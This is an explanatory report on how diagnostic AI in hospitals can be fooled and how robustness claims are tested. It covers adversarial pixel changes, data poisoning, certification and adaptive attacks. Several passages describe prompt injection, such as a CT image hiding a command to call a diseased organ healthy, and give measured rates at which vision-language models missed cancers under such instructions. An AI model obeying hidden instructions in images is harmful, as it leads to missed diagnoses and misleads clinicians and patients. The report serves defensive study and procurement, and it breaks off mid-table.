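# Deploying adversarially robust diagnostic AI in healthcare: accountability, patient harm and clinician oversight

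## Background: diagnostic AI, the ways it can be fooled, and the people involved

A diagnostic model is an AI system that takes patient data, such as a scan, and outputs a finding, a score or a suggested diagnosis. Most models that read medical images are neural networks, programs that learn to link patterns of pixels to diseases from thousands of labelled examples. Such a model can do well on ordinary patients and still fail when someone deliberately alters its data. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving the right output when someone alters its input within a stated limit. Developers can make a model more robust through training or by adding defences around it, which produces a hardened model. The protection is partial and often reduces accuracy on unaltered scans, so a hospital's decision to buy a hardened model affects patient safety.

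### What the model does in a clinic

How much a diagnostic model affects a patient's care depends on how the hospital uses it. Some models only make suggestions, such as marking a suspicious area on a mammogram for a radiologist, who views the same image and judges whether the mark matters. Triage models set the order in which clinicians read cases. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts in which a model flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them early. The trial found no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis, so hospitals weighing the risks of triage should not assume it has a benefit. Other models act alone, issuing a result before any clinician has read the data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the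 marketing of the first such system in 2018, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues noted in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019).

When a model only makes suggestions, a person who can see the scan can still catch a wrong output. A fooled triage model harms patients through delay, for example by putting the scan of a woman with cancer at the bottom of the pile. When a model acts alone, nobody checks its output. A model's role can also change in use. If a busy department stops reading the scans that its triage model ranks lowest, the model is acting alone on those patients, even if the manufacturer sold it only for triage.

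A scan usually passes through other systems before a diagnostic model analyses it. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospital trusts send images from their local systems to a shared platform, which forwards each image to the product for that disease, body part and type of scan. The product then returns its interpretation to the platform. (Products start in shadow mode, a test period before live use.) Someone with the right access could alter an image at any point along this route. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists similar points of attack: the imaging data before the model analyses it, the image-processing infrastructure, and the transfer between systems.

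### Counting a model's errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. It flags 45 of the 50 patients with pneumonia and 95 of the 950 without it. The five patients it misses are false negatives, and the 95 it flags wrongly are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears, here 855 out of 950, also 90%. Even so, only 45 of the 140 flagged patients, about a third, have pneumonia, because far more patients are without the disease than with it.

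Figures like these measure a model's clean performance, meaning its performance on unaltered data. They do not limit the errors an attacker can cause. An attacker might want a false positive so that an insurer pays for an unnecessary operation, or a false negative so that a disease is overlooked, and can target a single patient in either case.

### How someone can fool a model on purpose

An adversarial input is patient data that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong output. If f is the model and x is the original scan, the attacker looks for a change d, no larger than a limit e, such that f(x + d) differs from f(x). A scan is a grid of numbers, so x + d is the scan with a little added to or taken from each pixel, and e commonly caps the change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) puts the breaking point of one COVID-19 classifier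 at e = 0.021, which lets each pixel move by at most 2.1% of the full intensity range. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites work in which even smaller changes of e = 0.004, about one step on a 256-step grey scale, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

The short definition assumes that the model was right about x and that the change leaves the medical content of the scan intact. Painting a tumour out of an image would break the second assumption, and it would deceive the radiologist too. Adversarial inputs are difficult for a hospital because the radiologist may see nothing wrong. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) makes this point at the start of its review.

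Researchers disagree about how much adversarial noise differs from ordinary image errors. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* argues that scanner calibration, image compression and faulty transmission disturb pixels by similar amounts, so clinical systems may already be failing for this reason with no attacker present. That claim seems too strong because, as Finlayson and colleagues stress, adversarial noise is not random. The attacker computes the particular pattern that misleads the model most, and the chance of that pattern arising by accident is close to zero, even when a compression artefact changes the pixels by the same amount.

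Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants, without anyone having to alter the harmed patient's scan. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted examples can be enough, however large the training set. In their hypothetical case, an insider adds about 250 images to a set of a million, 0.025% of the total, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in particular groups of patients. The insiders they describe hold ordinary jobs, such as radiology technician or research coordinator. The same count may not hold for models that classify images, because the main work they cite for the claim that dataset size does not matter tested large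 language models, which produce text.

Prompt injection is text or images hidden in a model's input that the model treats as instructions or facts. It threatens models that take instructions in language, including newer ones that write reports from scans, but not classifiers that only turn pixels into a score. Behrends, reporting for Healthcare in Europe on the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, describes an abdominal CT image with a hidden command to ignore any disease and call the organ healthy. Asan Medical Center, a hospital in Seoul, reported that its researchers and a colleague at Inha University Hospital found medical language models vulnerable to prompt injection in more than 94% of cases. The attacks led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading general models at the time, to recommend that pregnant patients take drugs that can harm a fetus. Those models were giving medical advice, so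 the result does not carry over directly to models that read scans.

Ordinary errors, unlike all of these, are unintended, and over many patients they occur at roughly the rates expected from the model's performance on clean data. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, for example when a hospital replaces the scanners that produced the model's training images. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2026), a US advisory body, lists drift, data poisoning and adversarial attacks as separate risks in its governance guide for hospitals, but they are harder to tell apart on the ward. An adversarial input leaves the model unchanged, so the model will still pass a later test on clean scans. Poisoning changes the model itself, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that its effects can be mistaken for drift or for familiar disparities between patient groups. They estimate that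 detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, but the estimate is based on modelling rather than real cases.

### Insiders and their motives

Finlayson and colleagues published their article in *Science* as a policy paper in March 2019, and it was the first to present the problem in those terms to people outside computer science. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits it with the first systematic documentation of such attacks across radiology, genomics and clinical risk models. This overstates the breadth of the experiments. The *Science* article reports successful attacks on three medical image classifiers, plus illustrations from other kinds of data. In its best-known example, a model rates a photograph of a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers add noise invisible to the human eye, the same model rates the mole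 as malignant with 100% confidence.

Its lasting contribution is to explain who would want to fool diagnostic AI. Finlayson and colleagues focused on people already inside the healthcare system rather than outside hackers, and above all on American medical billing. Doctors and hospitals there already shape their records to get claims past insurers' automated checks. Some bill for a more expensive service than they provided, while others stay within the rules but leave out an accurate diagnosis code that insurers tend to reject. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm melanoma before paying for a mole's removal, a fraudster might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checked for that, the fraudster might start making invisible alterations to the right patient's photograph.

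People may manipulate a model's input for reasons other than greed. For example, a doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid might word the record so that the prescription passes a risk model's check. Some manipulations also don't look like tampering. Rotating an image to a chosen angle can fool a classifier, but the angle may not seem suspicious because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. A claim that a model is robust to limited changes in each pixel does not cover such rotations. Manipulation is also harder to recognize in borderline cases, where experts themselves may disagree on whether a mole is cancerous.

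All this shows motive and opportunity for attacks, but actual attacks are only inferred. Finlayson and colleagues proposed smaller steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, instead of asking regulators to hold back vulnerable models until they were resilient. They expected that making the models resilient would take too long, and that holding them back would do patients more harm than good.

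### Whether it has happened

No confirmed attack of this kind on a diagnostic model in clinical use had become public by late 2026. Finlayson and colleagues knew of none in health care in 2019, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Specialists still mostly describe such attacks as hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues label their eight attack scenarios as projections. The 2026 chest X-ray study, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, treats maliciously suppressing a finding as a theoretical possibility. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiology professor Renato Cuocolo describes a future extortionist who mixes fake data into a hospital's records and sells the list of what is genuine.

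Several reports look like counterexamples and are not:

- *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) opens with the claim that attackers increasingly target radiological images and diagnostic AI, but attaches no case to it.
- Behrends places the CT image with the hidden command among "real-world cases", without giving a hospital, a date or a patient for it in that passage.
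- The AI Incident Database carries a report on the Asan study, which was research.
- HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) concerns a weakness that the security company's own staff found in a tool that writes up consultations. The tool does not diagnose.

An anonymous web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, alleges that someone altered chest X-rays before they reached a screening model at an NHS trust, and that this was confirmed in May 2026. The page names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no news coverage appears to support the claim. It also alleges that three national bodies were notified, so it should be possible to confirm the event if it happened. The story remains a rumour until a regulator or the trust confirms it.

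The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because even the people best placed to notice an attack often couldn't. Radiologists may not see that an image has been altered, and poisoning can look like drift. Hospitals also don't publish much of what they find. According to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (2026), NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409, about 14%, to the data protection regulator. Many of the others may not have needed referral, and a data breach is not the same as a fooled model, but a count of public cases clearly misses many incidents. Even a widely known attack can take a long time to understand. Criminals attacked the pathology provider Synnovis in June 2024, and East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust's *Synnovis data incident* records that the trust received confirmation only in December 2025 that the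 breach had affected its patients' data.

Attacks on diagnostic models are probably rare, though nobody has the data to estimate how often they happen. Criminals have simpler ways to make money from hospitals, such as ransomware. Health-ISAC (2026), which tracks threats to the health sector, counted 455 ransomware incidents against health organisations worldwide in 2025. A gang that can lock a hospital's files has little reason to add noise to mammograms to fool an AI model.

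### The four parties

Four parties are involved when a hospital uses a diagnostic model. The manufacturer builds the model and places it on the market. The deployer is the hospital or health system that puts it into use. The clinician works with its output, and the patient bears the consequences. Their legal duties vary by jurisdiction, but their practical roles are fairly constant.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
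|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, the model's inner workings, its own test results | Training, hardening, updates, and what it discloses to buyers |
| Deployer | Its scanners, networks, access logs and local results | Which model it buys, who can touch the images, and whether the model suggests, triages or acts alone |
| Clinician | The scan, the patient and the model's output | Whether to accept the output, and often the data that goes in |
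| Patient | Usually only the diagnosis | Their own account of symptoms, and sometimes photographs or readings taken at home |

The manufacturer knows the model but may never see the route an image takes through a particular hospital, while the hospital deploying the model knows that route but less about the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that health organisations often cannot verify the integrity of a supplier's model, or even see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors and open-source software. A hospital that cannot make these checks has to rely on documents.

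Any of the four can also be an attacker. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, sort potential attackers by what they can access. Patients rarely have access to the model, but in telemedicine they supply some of the data, and one might want a false negative to avoid stigma or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians cannot look inside the model, but they can query it and control what it reads, which puts them in a strong position to commit insurance fraud. A company that provides the model as a cloud service may control the training data or the model itself. The survey also includes two outsiders. Insurers have perhaps the largest financial stake but little direct access, and criminals get in through old and unpatched hospital systems, including the archives that store scans.

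### An invented hospital

In this report's running example, which is invented, a hospital screens 10,000 women for breast cancer, 60 of whom have it. The hospital must choose between two diagnostic models. On clean mammograms, the original model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 54 of the 60 cancers and misses 6. The hardened model has a sensitivity of 87%, so it flags about 52 and misses about 8.

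When nobody is attacking, and before any radiologist review, the hardened model misses 1.8 more cancers than the original for every 10,000 women screened. But it withstands some alterations, up to a stated limit, that would fool the original. The hospital can check the three-point gap in sensitivity on its own past mammograms, but it has no comparable way to find out how likely an attack is.

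## What a robustness test proves and what it leaves out

Suppose that, in the invented breast-screening example, the manufacturer backs its hardened model only with the claim that no attack succeeded in 300 attempts, with changes of up to 4/255 (about 1.6% of the intensity range) per pixel. The hospital would learn little from this claim even if it were true, because an attacker could make other alterations. Manufacturers can offer several kinds of evidence: accuracy under attack, adversarial training, a mathematical certificate, and results on noisy or blurred scans.

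### Accuracy under attack

In the usual test, the tester alters each scan in a test set with a standard attack algorithm, up to a perturbation limit e, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. Good testers repeat this at several limits. The May 2026 chest X-ray audit *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* ran this test at several limits on DenseNet121, a widely used image network, after training it further on 600 X-rays. The test set had 150 images, split equally among COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, so random guessing would score 33.3%.

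| Limit e (share of intensity range) | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.3% | none given |
| 0.021 | 62.0% | 54.2–69.8% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% | 56.3–71.7% |
| 0.064 | 60.0% | 52.2–67.8% |
| 0.107 | 52.0% | 44.0–60.0% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% | 35.4–51.3% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% | 27.1–42.3% |

The drop from 89.3% to 62.0% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 150 images, but its exact size is uncertain. The 62.0% could be off by about eight points either way, and the 89.3% on clean images, for which the audit gives no interval, by about five. As the audit acknowledges, a network trained on 600 images may also be more fragile than a commercial product. Its conclusion that the weakness is "architecturally embedded" goes too far, because it tested only one architecture, trained in one way.

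Overall accuracy also doesn't show which patients are harmed. At the smallest limit, the model correctly classified 21 of 50 normal patients, down from 39, and 36 of 50 COVID-19 patients, down from all 50. It classified 13 of the 14 missed COVID-19 patients as having other pneumonia. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues argue for weighting errors by their clinical consequences, because confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatments.

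In the table, accuracy rises from 62.0% to 64.0% when the limit doubles from 0.021 to 0.043. Worst-case accuracy can't rise this way, because every change that fits under the smaller limit also fits under the larger one. The 57 images that the model misread at 0.021 must therefore have harmful alterations at 0.043 too, but the test found only 54 misread images at that limit. The likely cause is the attack, which worked in one step. It calculated once which way to move each pixel and then moved them all by the full amount, so it could overshoot. Stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps, recalculate the direction after each one and stay within the limit.

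The choice of attack can greatly change the result. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several strong attacks, at a limit of 4/255, which is smaller than any limit in the X-ray audit. The models scored roughly 0% on all five medical image sets. The audit used different images and networks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who sees 62% after a one-step attack should suspect that the true figure is much lower.

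Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack can only uncover more failures on the same images. Published medical tests have often set that bound too high. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray models and found that every one drew its conclusions from a single dataset, and nine from a single architecture. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them for very few steps. When the reviewers ran their own tests on three datasets and seven models, their conclusions about robustness changed with the dataset and the architecture.

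### Adversarial training

A developer who can attack a model can also train it on the results. Ordinary training searches for model settings θ that make the error L small on average over the training images x and their correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that search:

min over θ of E [ max over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ], where d is no larger than e

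The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change d that makes the error on a given scan as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model's settings to keep the error small even with that change. E is the average over scans. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of training scans, trains the model on the altered scans with their correct labels, and attacks again, because the updated model has new weak points.

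If the developer could find the true maximum every time, a small value for the whole expression would be a guarantee. This isn't feasible for a large network, so developers use PGD as a stand-in. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The errors it reached clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD doesn't miss much, although the researchers acknowledged that rare, much worse alterations might exist. Their hardened model correctly classified only 46% of a standard set of small colour photographs under the strongest attack they tried.

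Medical results look better than that, but on easier tasks. Mouton and colleagues' hardened models scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack, while the ordinary ones scored about zero. On breast ultrasound, the hardened model scored 74.8% on clean images and 64.8% under attack. These are balanced accuracies, which count each class equally regardless of its number of patients. The images measured 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a mammogram, and training took about ten times the usual computing. Hardening also somewhat reduced performance on clean images.

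Adversarial training helps a model resist the kinds of alterations it was trained on, but helps much less against others. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, robustness improved as the share of attacked images in training rose, but even at 75% it didn't return to clean levels. The hardest alterations to resist were made with a diffusion model, an image generator that can make plausible changes to a whole scan. When a manufacturer describes a model as "adversarially trained", it is therefore natural to ask which alterations the training included.

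### A certificate, worked through

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, because it guarantees that no alteration below a certain size will change the model's output, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing is the certification method that scales best to large networks, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee now in common use.

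The smoothed model makes many copies of a scan, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them, and outputs the most common answer. If an attacker alters the scan slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the vote can't swing far. Let σ be the spread of the noise and p the share of copies that vote for the winning answer. Cohen and colleagues showed that after an alteration of size s the winner keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ) of the vote, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The answer is safe while that share stays above one half. This gives the certified radius:

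R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and p = 0.95. The inverse normal of 0.95 is 1.645, so R is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 scan changes by the same amount, the size is 224 times that amount. An alteration of size 0.41 spread evenly over the scan therefore changes each pixel by about 0.0018, which is under 0.2% of the intensity range and less than half a step on a 256-step grey scale.

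Compare some alterations that an attacker might actually want:

- Moving every pixel by 0.021, the smallest limit in the X-ray audit, has a total size of 0.021 × 224, or 4.7. This is more than eleven times the certified radius.
- Changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.3, roughly what it takes to paint a small lesion in or out, has a size of 20 × 0.3, or 6.0. The certificate offers no protection against this.

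More noise gives a larger radius, but a radius of 6.0 would require too much. The radius depends on how sure the tester is of p, and even when 100,000 noisy copies all agree, R is just under 4σ. Reaching 6.0 would therefore take noise with a spread of about 1.6, well over the full distance from black to white, which would make the scan unreadable. Sharper scans tolerate more noise, but a lesion also covers more pixels in them, so the problem remains. Such a certificate would also be undesirable, because a model guaranteed to give the same answer whether or not that patch changes might be ignoring real lesions too.

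In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues used real scans to certify models that outline structures pixel by pixel, scoring the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. As they raised the noise from 0.25 to 1.0, the certified score for lungs on chest X-rays fell from 0.95 to 0.90 in their best network. For collarbones, the smallest structures in the test, it fell from 0.78 to 0.28. Early tumours are often small too, so a screening service should not rely on a certificate obtained for large organs.

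The guarantee covers only the voting version of the model, so a hospital that runs the original model without the vote has no guarantee. Certifying is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph on 2019 hardware. Voting without certifying, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the model declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force such abstentions, so a clinic needs a plan for scans that come back without an answer.

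Even inside its radius, a certificate guarantees only that the output won't change, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model that gives every input the same answer would receive a certificate for every input. A breast-screening model that cleared every woman would do so. An image that someone has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then applies to the output the attacker caused. A hospital should therefore ask for certified accuracy, the share of test scans that the model both reads correctly and certifies to the stated radius. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0.

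Cullen and colleagues suspect that certificates may do more harm than good, because buyers will hear "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radius for each scan learns where to search. These are good reasons to describe certificates carefully and keep individual radii private, but a certificate can still be useful to a hospital that knows how small the radius is.

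### Certifying the confidence score

Many diagnostic models output a confidence score with each finding, and a department may use that score for triage. An attacker could change the score without changing the finding, and ordinary certificates don't cover this. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to cover it for medical images, and it focuses on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time on scans to which it gives 80% confidence.

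One method sorts scans into groups by confidence and calculates, for each group, an upper bound on the gap between confidence and accuracy under any alteration up to a total size of 0.1. The bound adds three terms: the gap on clean scans, a margin for the limited number of scans, and the most that confidence could change, estimated from how steeply it changes around each scan. Across 11 image sets and five kinds of alteration, the bound held in about 90% to 99% of groups when the new scans resembled those used to set it. It held much less often on three sets where they didn't, in as few as 23% of groups for one network.

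The guarantee fails in up to a tenth of groups under good conditions, so it is better described as an estimate. Its weak point is that the method measures steepness at the scan itself, although the steepness may increase a short distance away. The bounds were also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.6 above or below the actual mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with well-calibrated confidence can still misread an altered scan. For now, hospitals can use the method to compare models, but they shouldn't use it to set a triage threshold.

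### Noise and blur are a different question

Manufacturers may also report how well a model performs on blurred, low-contrast or compressed images. Hospitals need to know this because such faults occur every day. But these faults are not designed to mislead the model, so the results don't show how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes probabilistic from adversarial robustness. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model still gives the right output after a random change within a set limit. A model is adversarially robust on a scan only if no change within that limit can produce a wrong output. If one in a million permitted changes to a scan fools the model, its adversarial robustness on that scan is zero, even though its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%.

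Zhang and colleagues consider the random measure more useful in medicine, where worst cases may be unrepresentative. That is a fair argument for everyday safety, since their results show that accuracy can fall sharply without an attacker. A common network correctly classified 90.7% of clean bowel-tissue images, but only 66.0% when they were out of focus and 40.2% with motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better with motion blur, at 40.7%. High accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of performance even under ordinary faults. A hospital worried about fraud or sabotage still needs the adversarial test, even if a model scores well on the random measure.

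The two kinds of robustness overlap in practice. Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with artificial noise, blur and compression, and the hardened models did better on four of the five sets, all except chest X-rays for pneumonia. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. Hardening might therefore be useful in a hospital with ageing scanners even if no attacker ever appears. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, though, because they hadn't trained the ordinary models on corrupted images, which takes less computation than hardening and might have removed much of the difference.

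### Why defences pass standard tests and then fail

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial inputs, but the published record of these defences is poor. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the best-known audits. In the first, researchers got past all ten detection methods they examined. In the second, they found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference only appeared robust, and they broke all seven. In the third, they broke all thirteen defences they tested, which had been published between 2018 and 2020. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

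Most of those defences had passed their inventors' tests, but they failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A standard attack relies on the gradient, a calculation of which small pixel changes would increase the model's error fastest. Some defences scramble or flatten the gradient, often by accident. For instance, if a program rounds every pixel to a few grey levels before the model reads the scan, tiny changes seem to have no effect, and the standard attack has no direction to follow. The harmful alterations still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them another way, such as by working on a similar model that lacks it.

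The seven defences from 2018 relied on this illusion, which is usually called gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists gradient masking as a common cause of inflated results, along with weak attack settings, such as too few steps, and testing too few types of attack.

Even strong standard test suites miss some attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines recent defences that add dummy classes, extra outputs that correspond to no real diagnosis. AutoAttack, a suite that many buyers would regard as the best available test, pushes an image towards whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach. These defences make the dummy class the easiest to reach, where the image does no harm, and AutoAttack doesn't go on to look for alterations that would cause a real misdiagnosis. It therefore severely overestimates how robust these defences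 are.

The X-ray audit contains a small example of the same trap. It tried having the model vote over five slightly shifted or mirrored versions of each scan, and accuracy at the smallest limit rose from 61.3% to 72.7%. But the audit had computed the alterations against the model without the vote. An attacker who knew about the vote would aim at all five versions, so the 72.7% is probably too high. (The audit also tried what it calls Gaussian smoothing, which brought accuracy down to 34.7%. This was simple blurring, and has nothing to do with randomized smoothing.)

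Adaptive attacks used to need a specialist's time. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them without help. Agents have become much more capable since early 2025, so that figure is best read as a minimum. Manufacturers no longer have to spend a lot of money on a first adaptive test, but attackers can also mount these attacks for less.

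Two approaches, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, have held up under adaptive testing, but each has the limits already described. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see. None of this evidence covers prompt injection, which needs separate tests.

### What 300 failed attacks show

The invented manufacturer reported no successes in 300 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the result rules out a success rate above roughly 1% with 95% confidence.

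That conclusion holds only for attacks like those tried, on scans like those used. The calculation treats the 300 attempts as a random sample of all the attacks that matter, but a real attacker isn't limited to the attacks in that sample. If the manufacturer ran a one-step attack 300 times, the hospital knows what would probably happen on the 301st run, but almost nothing about what would happen with PGD, a rotated image or an attack designed to get past the defence. The attempts also need to be independent, so thirty tries on each of ten mammograms are much weaker evidence than one try on each of 300.

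A 1% attack success rate is not necessarily small. An insider who can submit altered scans repeatedly, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

### Questions for the manufacturer

An honest robustness claim often sounds modest. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which tests small image models, describes its own attack results as "stress testing rather than formal robustness assurance" and states that it tried no adaptive attacks. Wording like that should count in a manufacturer's favour. The invented hospital has so far received a limit and a count, and should ask for the rest in writing:

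- **Which attacks did you run?** A one-step attack alone is too weak. Ask for attacks with many steps and several random starts, a standard suite, and some alterations other than pixel noise, such as rotations and changes made with an image generator. If the claim rests on a certificate, ask whether the hospital will receive the smoothed model or the original.
- **Up to what limit, and how did you measure it?** A limit per pixel and a limit on total size are very different: 4/255 per pixel can add up to a total of 3.5 on a 224 by 224 scan. Ask for accuracy at several limits, including one large enough to defeat the model. If accuracy rises as the limit grows, or never collapses, the attack is probably faulty.
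- **On which data?** The useful answer gives the number of patients, the scanners, the image resolution and a margin of error. It also separates missed cancers from false alarms. Results on thumbnail images or on one public dataset may not carry over to the hospital's mammograms.
- **Who did the testing?** Developers have repeatedly failed to break their own defences when outsiders soon could. Ask whether an independent team tested the version now on sale, and ask for its full report.
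- **Did the testers know how the defence works, and did they try to defeat it?** If they saw only the finished product, their result applies to an uninformed attacker. Ask how long they spent on adaptive attacks, what they tried, and what came closest to working.

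## Weighing harm from attacks against harm from the defence

With good answers to those questions, the hypothetical hospital would know how each model performs with and without an attack, but it would still have to decide which one to buy. The hardened model misses more cancers when there is no attack, so buying it would harm some patients to protect others from an attack that may never come. A sensible choice depends on how much harm an attack would cause, how much harm the defence would cause, and which patients the defence would harm.

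### How a fooled model hurts patients

A missed disease is the most obvious harm. A woman whose mammogram misses her cancer has little reason to see a doctor, so the cancer may grow until the next screening round, often two or three years later. False alarms also cause harm. AuntMinnieEurope, reporting on a pneumonia model, lists extra imaging, antibiotics, hospital admissions and anxiety among the possible consequences. In triage, false alarms can also harm patients whose own scans are unaltered, because a patient with a collapsed lung has to wait if altered X-rays of healthy people fill the top of the queue.

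An attack can also cause a model to misdiagnose one disease as another. In an example from the August 2026 study *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, a model misidentified fluid around the lungs as emphysema after the researchers altered the image. A doctor who trusted that result might treat the patient for emphysema and leave the fluid untreated.

A flaw in a diagnostic model can harm patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's mistake affects only that radiologist's patients. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden in Plain Sight* how data poisoning could cause such widespread harm. In a public set of 26,684 chest X-rays, they changed some of the training labels from pneumonia to no finding, targeting one age or sex group at a time. The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while other groups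 were largely unaffected. The bias also appeared on X-rays from two other collections, so a poisoned model could show the same bias at different hospitals. Adversarial training does not protect against this attack because it relies on correct training labels.

### What attacks have done in experiments

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on images of 18 confirmed cancers, ranging from CT slices to photographs of melanomas. Each of the 594 attacks added an instruction to report a healthy organ, either in the accompanying text or inside an image.

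The instruction raised the share of lesions missed from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Text too small or faint for a person to notice easily worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the Claude models.

The researchers also tried telling the models to answer ethically, and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither defence worked for three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attacks' success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The study used only 18 images, and because all of them showed cancer, it could not measure false alarms.

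Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, measured errors in both directions. They tested four models on eight kinds of task, such as spotting a polyp or a surgical sponge, using 100 video clips from operations and endoscopies. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | No attack | Misleading text in the request | Misleading writing throughout the video |
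|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

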